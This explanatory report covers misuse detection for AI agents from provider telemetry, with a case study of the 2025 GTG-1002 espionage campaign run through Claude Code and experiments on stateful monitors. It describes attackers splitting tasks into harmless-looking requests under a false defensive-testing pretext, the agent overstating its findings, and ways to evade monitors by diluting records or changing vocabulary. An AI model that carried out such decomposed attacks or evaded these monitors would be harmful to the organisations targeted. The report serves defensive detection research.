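# Detecting misuse of AI agents from usage records: request patterns, agent software and chains of authority

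## What a provider can see when an AI system is used

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using tools to read files, run commands or search the web. The result of each step shapes the next. Most people and companies that use agents send requests over the internet to a company that runs the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon Web Services (AWS). Systems on both sides automatically record this traffic, and engineers call these records telemetry. Misuse detection from usage records means trying to find the few cases in which someone uses an agent for hacking, fraud, illicit copying of a model or other abuse.

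Misuse is easier to detect in a chatbot's answers than in an agent's actions. When a chatbot drafts a phishing email, all the harmful content is in one reply, which a filter can check. In agentic misuse, the model uses tools to carry out the harmful steps, and any one step can look like routine work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the report's hacking cases, AI agents did the work directly or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic had first documented this way of working in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign.

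*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for watching agents, named three measures: identifiers that mark an agent's requests, real-time monitoring, and activity logs for reconstructing incidents. The paper argued that companies that serve agents can take all three because inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. This happens at the deployment boundary, the point where outside requests reach a model or agent and its outputs and actions leave. The paper also acknowledged that these companies do not account for all agent activity. When someone runs a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, a provider has nothing to record.

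### The path of one task

Suppose a system administrator at a retail chain wants to check the chain's web server for known security holes. She types the request into an IT-support application that the chain rents from a software firm. The application passes it to a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and calls it in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a message containing fixed instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the administrator's request. It also sends an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify and bill the customer whose software is calling the model. The key belongs to an account, which is the provider's file on that customer, with contact and payment details. In this case the account is the software firm's, and neither the retail chain nor the administrator has one.

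The model first returns a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The tool might be a scanner that looks for open network ports, and the argument might be the server's address. The scaffold runs the scanner, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which returns the next tool call. The loop might run forty times before the administrator gets her answer. An intruder trying to break into the same server could send much the same requests.

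The firm that runs the application knows the most about the user. It can record her login, network address and typed text. It cannot see other firms' traffic, so it cannot tell if fifty other customers of the same model are scanning the same server on the same afternoon.

The scaffold's operator knows the most about an agent's actions and can check what a command actually did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a scaffold that can run on a developer's own machine, and Anthropic lets customers export an entry for every model request and completed tool call to a collector they choose. But an attacker usually operates his own scaffold, so he tends to hold the fullest record of the attack and will not share it. He also decides whether the scaffold keeps a log, and he can delete the log.

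Many customers reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models from several developers. AWS runs the account and the billing, and prompts and outputs pass through its machines. It may store some of that traffic to look for abuse, under rules that differ by model, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share the stored inputs and outputs with the models' developers. AWS says it copies each developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, so developers have no access to Bedrock logs or customers' prompts. Customers can also turn on their own log, which records full requests, full responses and the role that made each call, and AWS says that neither it nor the developers can read this log. If AWS's statements are accurate, a developer could have no direct record of an attack that someone ran with its model.

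An AI developer sees far more when customers call its API directly than when a cloud company processes the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft Foundry, while the cloud company processes it on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. With direct calls, the developer handles every prompt and output and can compare thousands of customers with one another. Among the other companies on the path, only a cloud platform can do this, and only for its own customers.

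Even so, the provider's view is limited in two ways. First, the provider can use the API key to trace a request to the software firm, but not to one of the firm's users unless the firm adds an end-user identifier, a pseudonymous code for each user. Second, the provider cannot directly observe tools that run outside its own systems. Anthropic distinguishes server-side tools such as web search, which it runs itself, from client-side tools such as the command line, which run in the customer's environment. If the scanner runs on the client side, the provider receives the command that the model wrote and whatever output the scaffold sends back. It cannot confirm that the scaffold ran the command, that the output is genuine, or that the scanned server belongs to the retail chain.

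At the end of the path, the scanned server's owner can log a connection from some network address and perhaps a login attempt, but cannot see the prompt and usually cannot tell that a model chose the action. Outside tools also keep records under their own rules. For example, OpenAI warns developers that data sent to a third-party server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting tools to agents, falls under that third party's retention policy.

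When a workflow uses several agents, information about it is divided further. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) give the example of a workflow in which one agent's approval screen lists three tools, another's lists four, and no screen shows the combined sequence of eleven. The example comes from a catalogue of possible threats that they compiled with the help of generative AI, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

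### Content and metadata

Two kinds of information travel along this path. Content includes prompts, outputs and the arguments of tool calls. Metadata is the information around the content, such as times, sizes, accounts and network addresses. Customers guard their content, and companies promise to limit how much of it they keep, but those promises often don't cover metadata. OpenAI, for example, lets some customers choose the region where it stores their content, but exempts "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics and billing information.

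Logging software also treats the content of messages differently from data about them. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, from OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes shared formats for telemetry, lists the counts of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as "Recommended" fields and the text of messages as "Opt-In". By default, Claude Code's export includes the length of a prompt but redacts the words, and it includes the name of a tool but not the arguments. A port scan launched from the command line therefore appears as a use of "Bash", the command-line tool, with a time, a duration, a size in bytes and a mark for success or failure. A programmer listing the files in a folder could produce the same entry, because the arguments that would distinguish the two are left out.

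Classifier outputs fall between content and metadata. A classifier is a program that scores a request, an output or a whole session for signs of misuse. AWS describes its classifiers as algorithms that assign a type of harm and a level of confidence. The score is derived from content but does not reproduce it, so OpenAI counts classifier outputs as metadata.

That matters most under zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing. The provider's systems must still process the text to answer it, and a classifier can score it then. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, and it reserves the right to keep the text itself where the law requires or where its systems flag a session. The larger loss is the ability to compare records over time, since a company can compare only the records it still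 holds. The period for which it holds them is the retention window. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing ZDR-compatible safety systems assess each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several.

### Three groups of signals

The records relevant to misuse fall into three groups: invocation patterns, the scaffold footprint and the authority chain. These are descriptive names that no industry standard defines. Even the common field names for agent records are unsettled. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development".

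An invocation pattern is how someone calls a model over time. Useful fields are the time of each request, the number of tokens in and out, the order of tool names, and the number of accounts that show the same rhythm. Nearly all of this is metadata, so it takes little storage and can be kept under most privacy arrangements, but it is ambiguous. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with fourteen specialists about the related problem of detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control. It rates activity at a non-human pace as a low-value signal because it is easy to mimic, and reports that a rogue agent's computing traffic is hard to tell from legitimate automation. The second difficulty applies directly to misuse, since a legitimate nightly job that checks ten thousand product descriptions also runs faster than any person and without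 breaks.

The scaffold footprint is the set of traces that the software around the model leaves in its requests. The traces are the fixed instructions, the names and descriptions of the tools, and client details such as a program's name and version. A scaffold sends much the same instructions and tool list with every call, so two accounts that send identical ones probably run the same software, even if their users type entirely different things. A provider could detect this without storing the text by keeping a hash, a short code computed from the text that is the same whenever the text is the same. Anthropic already holds hashes of requests briefly for a feature that helps customers diagnose caching, though it does not describe that feature as a way to detect abuse. A match identifies the software but not the user's purpose. For example, Anthropic's threat report names PentAGI, a publicly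 available framework for offensive security work, which authorised security testers and criminals can both download.

The authority chain is the line of permissions that runs from a person or organisation through software and agents to a single action. It includes every delegation, where someone or something passes on part of its permissions. The relevant fields are the account and key behind a request, the role under which the software acted, and the source of the approval for each tool call. For Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic offers customers a record of whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or existing permissions allowed it automatically. Records can also show delegation between agents. When an agent built on Claude Code starts a sub-agent, Anthropic's tracing feature, still in beta, nests the sub-agent's calls under those of its parent, so the customer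 sees the chain as one record.

This third group ought to distinguish the administrator from the intruder, who may differ only in whether they have permission, but in practice it has the most gaps. A commentary by the company TinyFish points out that OpenTelemetry's agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. Some products make the individual user harder to identify by design. In Slack channels, Claude can work under an identity shared by the whole organisation, and Anthropic cautions customers not to rely on the user fields to find out who gave it a task.

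A provider can also misjudge who is using a key or an account. Anyone who holds a stolen API key has its owner's permissions, and in one case in Anthropic's threat report an attacker used a victim's key for roughly three weeks. A proxy reseller passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, so those customers look like one or a few. Some resellers do not pay for the accounts. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes intruders who take over an AWS identity and sell access to the models it can use, while the account's owner is billed.

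### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a good detector built from these signals can produce mostly false positives, because misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are misuse. The base rate, the share of all sessions that are misuse, is then 1 in 100,000. A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions would find 90 of the 100 misuse sessions, but it would also flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. Only about 0.9% of its roughly 10,090 alerts would be correct.

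In general, with a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of alerts that are right is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the share of alerts that are right depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten true alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, a factor of more than a hundred.

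A second check is often easier to build than a detector that precise. For example, the check might review only the first detector's alerts, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

| | Misuse | Legitimate | Share of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first detector | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 81 | about 100 | about 45% |

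The service now misses 19 cases of misuse instead of 10, but it produces few enough alerts for its investigators to read. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take four people working eight-hour days, down from about 210.

Every figure in the example, including the 100, is an assumption. Public numbers on confirmed misuse are small, but they do not give a base rate. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises an Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure counts accounts rather than sessions, covers one kind of harm, and leaves out anyone Anthropic did not catch.

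The more doubtful assumption is that the second check is independent of the first. If it were, a legitimate session that the first check wrongly flagged would be no more likely than any other legitimate session to be wrongly flagged by the second. Usually it is more likely, because whatever made the session look bad the first time is still there. For example, authorised security testers write attack code, which sets off a classifier that reads content, and run scanners in quick succession, which sets off a check on the order of tool calls. Suppose that half of the 10,000 false alerts come from such testers and that the second check wrongly keeps 20% of those and 1% of the rest. About 1,050 false alerts then remain instead of 100, and the share of remaining alerts that are correct drops from 45% to 7%.

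Two classifiers trained on the same past cases will miss some of the same misuse, and two checks that rely on the same account record will both be fooled when someone has stolen the account's key. Evidence from outside the provider's traffic is more independent because it goes wrong for different reasons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources, alongside the company's own detection tools, as ways it finds suspicious activity. But a partner's tip or a victim's server log concerns a particular case and often arrives after the damage is done, so it is far more useful for confirming a suspicion than for sorting 10,000 alerts a day.

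## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation in which attackers used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It named the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the fullest account. The case is a hard test of detection from usage records because the attackers designed each request to look harmless.

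### How the attackers divided the work

The attackers began by building a scaffold around Claude Code. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study, that the scaffold ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools, and that MCP servers connected the model to such tools. One server ran commands on remote machines and another controlled a web browser. Others analysed code or confirmed that an attack had worked by waiting for the target to connect back. Most of the tools were open-source programs that anyone can download.

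An operator started an attack by entering a target. The framework split the job into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and separate Claude agents carried them out. The framework tracked the attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next, so no agent needed the whole plan.

The operators also gave the model a cover story. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the job as defensive testing. But according to Anthropic's shorter announcement under the same title, the operators told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, a request to scan a server came with a plausible reason that Anthropic could not easily check.

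Human operators chose the targets, and the model then did most of the work. It mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and keys, searched for valuable data and wrote up the results. The operators approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that a campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

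Guru and colleagues describe one intrusion in detail. The model found that a public web server could be tricked into sending requests on an outsider's behalf, and used this flaw to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected login keys and access tokens, used them to move to other machines, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final download.

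Anthropic says the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It says the tempo, volume of requests and patterns of activity support this figure, but it has not published the calculation. It does give times for two example sequences. Finding and exploiting a weakness took the model one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. In these examples, the operator's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%.

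These figures exclude the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part of the system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The operators also had to check the model's results, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

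### The corrected request rate

In its announcement of 13 November 2025, Anthropic originally put the speed of the attack at "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to say that, at the peak of the attack, the AI made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report also describes thousands of requests at peak activity, at sustained rates of several operations per second.

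Detecting thousands of requests a second calls for a different detector from detecting several a second. A customer sending thousands a second would stand out on volume alone, and a simple traffic limit could stop it. Several a second is normal for software. Ten agents each sending a request every three seconds together produce more than three a second, and a company with a few dozen programmers using coding agents could exceed that on an ordinary afternoon. Anthropic's report also uses the phrase "physically impossible request rates", which is fair in comparison with a person at a keyboard but not with other agents.

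### How Anthropic noticed the campaign

Anthropic's report attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack" and does not elaborate. Logan Graham, who heads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave the US Congress a little more detail in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He wrote that one of Anthropic's detection systems, which include classifiers for hacking and YARA rules (which search data for known patterns), triggered an immediate human investigation. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm.

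Neither account identifies the system that flagged the activity, and both kinds of system that Graham named can analyze content. The case therefore doesn't establish that metadata, such as request rates and session lengths, would have been enough to find the group. It does suggest that a single request was not enough, since Klein told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate in isolation and that the attack pattern emerged only in aggregate. VentureBeat's article attributes phrases to Anthropic's report that do not appear there, so it should be read with care, but Klein's remark is consistent with how the attackers had split up their tasks.

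The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so some of the group's accounts may have stayed active for part of that time. Counting the period before the investigation, up to 24 days may have passed between the first confirmed attack and the end of the investigation. That is slow compared with the attack, in which the model could go from a first scan to a foothold in a few hours. Investigators also needed records going back at least to the first confirmed attack to work out when the activity had begun.

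### What outsiders could check

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to verify its account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other defenders search for the same attacker. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack also complained about the missing indicators. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as "marketing guff" in an article by the news site BleepingComputer (archived by the AI Incident Database). BleepingComputer had asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

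Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. Graham later told Congress that the partners included other leading AI developers.

Private sharing answers only part of the complaint, because it can protect the partners but doesn't let anyone else test Anthropic's conclusions about who the attackers were or how much the model did alone. Publishing network addresses would not have helped much to show what usage records can reveal. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for more relevant details, including how the chains of agents operated, how often people had to intervene, and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Figures on session lengths and request rates, for both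 the attackers and ordinary customers, would be more useful still. Without them, outsiders can't estimate how many legitimate customers would set off an alarm tuned to catch GTG-1002.

### Signals that legitimate users share

Anthropic's records of the campaign showed several other invocation patterns, including long unattended work. The model ran for hours between approvals, and operations resumed over several days without an operator having to reconstruct earlier progress. But ordinary coding agents also run this way, and Anthropic's announcement describes such long runs as valuable for everyday work.

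The hours of activity showed that people were still involved. According to CyberScoop, usage logs suggested that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic treated this as circumstantial evidence of where the attackers were. This schedule would be a poor way to detect them, because most office workers keep similar hours.

The framework also attacked several targets at once, with a separate context for each. Coding agents also work on several projects in parallel, and a security firm may test several clients in the same week. GTG-1002's mix of targets, which included private companies and government agencies in several countries, was more unusual. But to see that mix, a provider has to read content, specifically the addresses or names in the tool calls. A large security firm might also have a similar list of clients,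 and the provider does not normally see the firm's contracts.

Anthropic also noted that far more data went into the model than text came out. The company took this as confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information and not writing explanations for a person to read. This warning sign has the same weakness as the others, since a coding agent that reads fifty files to change one line shows much the same imbalance.

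The order of steps distinguishes GTG-1002's attack from most programming work better than speed does. The model mapped a network, found a weakness, exploited it, collected credentials, tried them on other machines and gathered data. An ordinary coding agent has little reason to do these things in succession.

It is much less help with authorised security testers, who follow most of the same steps. Graham acknowledged that legitimate defenders use many of the same tools as the attackers did. Testers have also started to use agents. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about Stanford research in which an autonomous testing agent outperformed nine out of ten human professionals on a live network, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. A provider would probably struggle to distinguish the early requests of such an agent from those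 of GTG-1002.

The later steps differ more from those of a legitimate security test. In one of the intrusions, the model created a hidden account that would let the attackers return, downloaded the results of its database queries and sorted the data by intelligence value. A tester often needs only to prove that access was possible, although some exercises imitate a whole attack, including the theft. If the provider acts on the early steps, it will stop many legitimate tests, but if it waits for the later ones, the data may already be gone.

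The provider also has to reassemble the sequence of requests before judging it. GTG-1002's framework combined results from many sessions, and Anthropic banned more than one account, though it did not publish the number. A monitor that checked only one session might detect a scan but miss the use of its results in another. Researchers have tested in controlled experiments whether monitors can judge such sequences, but Anthropic has published no error rates for the systems it used in this case.

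### The study of 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues compared GTG-1002 with other attackers in the analysis of 832 banned accounts that Mishcon de Reya summarised. Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. The study includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail about the malicious activity.

For each account they summarised the activity, extracted the attacker's methods from the summary and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are goals such as stealing credentials, and lists techniques for achieving each one. The matching produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

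That comes to 16.7 observations per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so the study probably counted each technique only once per account. If so, the table of techniques doesn't show order, timing or repetition.

Each account also received a risk score between 0 and 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
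| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's capacity to help with the requested harm; access through the API or a coding agent |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential damage, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Claude graded the technical skill from the account's prompts and tool use. Anthropic says it adds the formula's three parts, rather than multiplying them as traditional risk equations do, because multiplying would make the whole score zero if any part were zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then appear to pose no risk. Anthropic cautions that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

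### Why counting techniques fails

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives little support for security teams' traditional view that a wide range of techniques is a sign of a capable and well-funded attacker. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the count accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and received the maximum score of 100, but several accounts in the low-risk group used more than 30.

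This is partly because a model can supply techniques that its user doesn't know. Attackers used to need years of training or a team of specialists to use a wide range of techniques, but now an unskilled attacker can ask a model for them.

The number also depends on what evidence the person counting has. MITRE ATT&CK's page on the campaign, which draws on public reporting, lists 26 entries, four fewer than Anthropic's total. It omits three techniques that Guru and colleagues name: remote login over SSH, exploitation of remote services, and archiving of collected data. All three belong to the stage after the attackers entered a network, about which Anthropic had published less.

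More fundamentally, a count discards the connections between steps. Suppose that two accounts each have a count of four because they use the same techniques: listing user accounts, stealing credentials, logging in to other machines and compressing files. The first account asks for a script for each technique over two months and never runs them against the same system. The second runs all four on one network in two hours, and the key it steals in the second step appears in the login command of the third. The count omits the order of the second account's steps, which shows that they lead towards theft, and the short time between them. It also omits the reuse of the stolen key, which shows that a person or a model used the result of one step to decide on the next.

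Guru and colleagues call this kind of coordination orchestration and argue that it set GTG-1002 apart. The group's agents read their own results and chose what to probe next, and people intervened at only a few points. ATT&CK has no identifier for this behaviour, so an analyst who maps an attack onto the catalogue cannot record the orchestration. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

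A director at Cribl, a company in the security industry, reaches a similar conclusion in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*. He points out that account discovery and remote logins are also routine administrative tasks, but become suspicious when they follow one another closely and lead to credential theft and data staging. He adds that speed alone proves nothing. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but its reasoning applies equally to a provider's records.

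The strongest single marker of high risk in the study was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used the model for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But a detector that looked only for lateral movement would have missed the other 778 accounts, and Anthropic expects the marker to become less useful as more attackers use models for it.

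The argument for using orchestration as a signal is stronger than the evidence, which comes mainly from one case. None of the listed parts of the risk score measures orchestration directly. GTG-1002's score of 100 is also based on what investigators had learned about the group's intent and victims, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could have singled out the group on its first day. Anthropic says it is developing detection signals for multistep autonomous execution and for attacks in which the model decides where to go next, but it has not published results for them.

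### What a sample of banned accounts leaves out

The study has no comparison group of legitimate customers. It can show that attackers often asked for a technique, but not how often penetration testers asked for it, so it gives no false-positive rate for any signal. A ban does not prove misuse either. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

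The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, so it also cannot show how much misuse the company missed. The 832 accounts could look the same even if 100 attackers went undetected for every one in the study.

This affects the study's most striking trend, a rise in the share of accounts with medium or higher risk from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, citing a shift towards techniques used once inside a network. They also accept that better detection may have contributed. Data on the banned accounts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

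Attackers missing from the sample may also differ from those in it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use Claude at all, since an American provider with a strong security team was likely to notice. She suspected that the group wanted to be seen. She said she would probably have built something in-house if she were in the group's position. An attack run that way would not appear in Anthropic's records.

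## Experiments on judging a series of requests

Researchers call GTG-1002's way of splitting up its work a decomposition attack. Each request can look harmless because the harm comes from combining the results. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who submitted fraudulent job applications and had language models draft their cover letters and answer interview questions, which is help that honest applicants also ask for.

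Splitting a task also makes some models more likely to comply. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of the parts on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over several turns of a conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh agent with no memory of the others. At least two models showed no meaningful rise.

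A stateless detector judges each request alone, so, like the fresh agent, it misses patterns that span several requests. A stateful detector also takes earlier requests into account. It might keep their full text, only the most suspicious messages, or a list of what the user has obtained so far.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that some sign, such as a network scan, is three times as likely in a step of an attack as in a step of legitimate work. Its likelihood ratio is then 3. A detector with memory can combine the signs from several steps:

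posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds of misuse before the detector has seen anything, and each LR is the likelihood ratio of one step. With the base rate assumed earlier, the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000. One sign raises them to 3 to 100,000, which is too low to justify action. Ten signs raise them to 0.59 to 1, and eleven raise them to 1.77 to 1, or a 64% chance of misuse. It takes thirteen signs to pass 90%. A stateless detector starts again from 1 to 100,000 at every request.

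Multiplying by 3 at each step is correct only if the steps are independent, both among attackers and among legitimate users. Otherwise each ratio has to account for the earlier steps. If every second step follows automatically from the one before it, each automatic step has a ratio of 1, and the detector needs 21 steps to pass even odds.

Dependence can also limit how high the odds can rise. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 customers are authorised security testers, who show the sign as often as attackers do. The first sign has a ratio of almost 3. But each further sign mostly rules out ordinary customers and leaves the testers, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 at the seventh sign and 1.01 at the eleventh. The odds never rise above 1 attacker to 100 testers, however long the record gets.

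Harmless requests count as evidence too, with ratios below 1. If a routine request has a ratio of 0.9, eleven of them cancel out one suspicious request with a ratio of 3, so an attacker can dilute the record with routine work. A detector can resist this by keeping only the suspicious requests. But a busy legitimate customer will produce a few suspicious requests by chance, and the detector will keep those as well.

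### Detectors that remember one user

The newest experiment, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from a 2025 dataset by Chen and colleagues. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated the tools' outputs. The monitors were language models that rated suspicion from 1 to 10, with the alarm threshold set so that they flagged at most 10% of the harmless records. With Gemma as the monitor, it caught 78% of the harmful tasks when given only the agent's current message and 96% when given the whole conversation.

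However, the monitor with the full history usually raised its first flag too early. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each harmful record, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The first flag fell inside this window in only 17% of harmful records, compared with 33% for the monitor without memory. Asking the full-history monitor to rate only the agent's current action raised its share to 43%. The best result, 50%, came from a monitor that first extracted relevant quotations and then scored them.

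An early flag is better than a late one for stopping an attack, but it gives an investigator little to justify a ban. Many of the early flags were on preparatory steps, and in one of the 21 that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened yet. The exact timing figures are uncertain because language models also marked where each window began, and two models chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 records checked.

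Most of the models used as monitors also flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed. An investigator deciding whether to look at an account could still find a refused request useful as evidence of what the user wanted.

Isak and Dressman tested a more compact kind of memory. Their detector, Magnet, reads only the model's outputs and marks which items on an expert-written list of capabilities each session has produced. It then combines the lists from all of a user's sessions and flags the user once they hold a set share of the items that some attack requires. The comparison used 336 scenarios, with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts on the benign side. The published percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 benign cases, which gives these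 approximate counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 75 | 3 |
| Keeps the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 6 |

Most of the gain came from having any memory at all, since Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the simpler detector. Magnet held up better when the researchers flooded the history with copies of one attack session. At 25 copies, the simpler detector's catch rate fell from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%. However, Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts. Because its list never shrinks, a legitimate customer who stays for years can also collect most of the items.

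In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues found a smaller benefit that depended on the model doing the judging. Their detector kept a memory of up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a much smaller model they trained for the task. Mixing in many benign queries still increased false positives for every detector they tried.

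### Detectors that compare accounts

All of these detectors rely on the provider knowing which requests belong to the same user or conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper's attacks, a supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, received a hacking exercise and passed small pieces of it, described as ordinary engineering, to GPT-5.2 agents in separate accounts. The supervisor solved 37–40% of the chosen exercises with these agents, and none with a standard scaffold.

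The monitor first uses GPT-4.1 mini to score how suspicious each request is. It also turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and assigns it to clusters of related requests from any account. If the request's score is high enough, or its clusters contain enough suspicious requests, GPT-4.1 mini reads the most suspicious requests in those clusters together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

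The researchers hid 50 such attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web assistants, and repeated the test with five samples of benign traffic. With ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81–87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4–3.1% of benign conversations. The same model without memory caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the model caught 66% of attacks with memory and 55% without, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of memory narrows as benign traffic grows very large.

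Memory also shortened the attacks. In one setting with the larger background, the paper's measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, which is still a lot for an attacker to complete. Users had negligible extra delay on about 99% of requests, because few reached the second stage.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that changing the vocabulary of a task could scatter its pieces over several clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor in response but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Memory also helped against ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

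*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no account data. It trains a small model to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even when they are about different topics. The system blocks a request if it lies close enough to even one earlier request. A second model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier verdict, so that popular harmless questions aren't blocked.

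The dataset had 3.62 million requests, including some that were parts of about 8,700 harmful goals. TwinGate caught about 77% of the harmful goals that were not in its training data and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. It first blocked an attacker at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker typically received one or two answers before then. The system ran on four graphics processors and handled more than 1,700 requests a second, with 99% taking less than 300 milliseconds.

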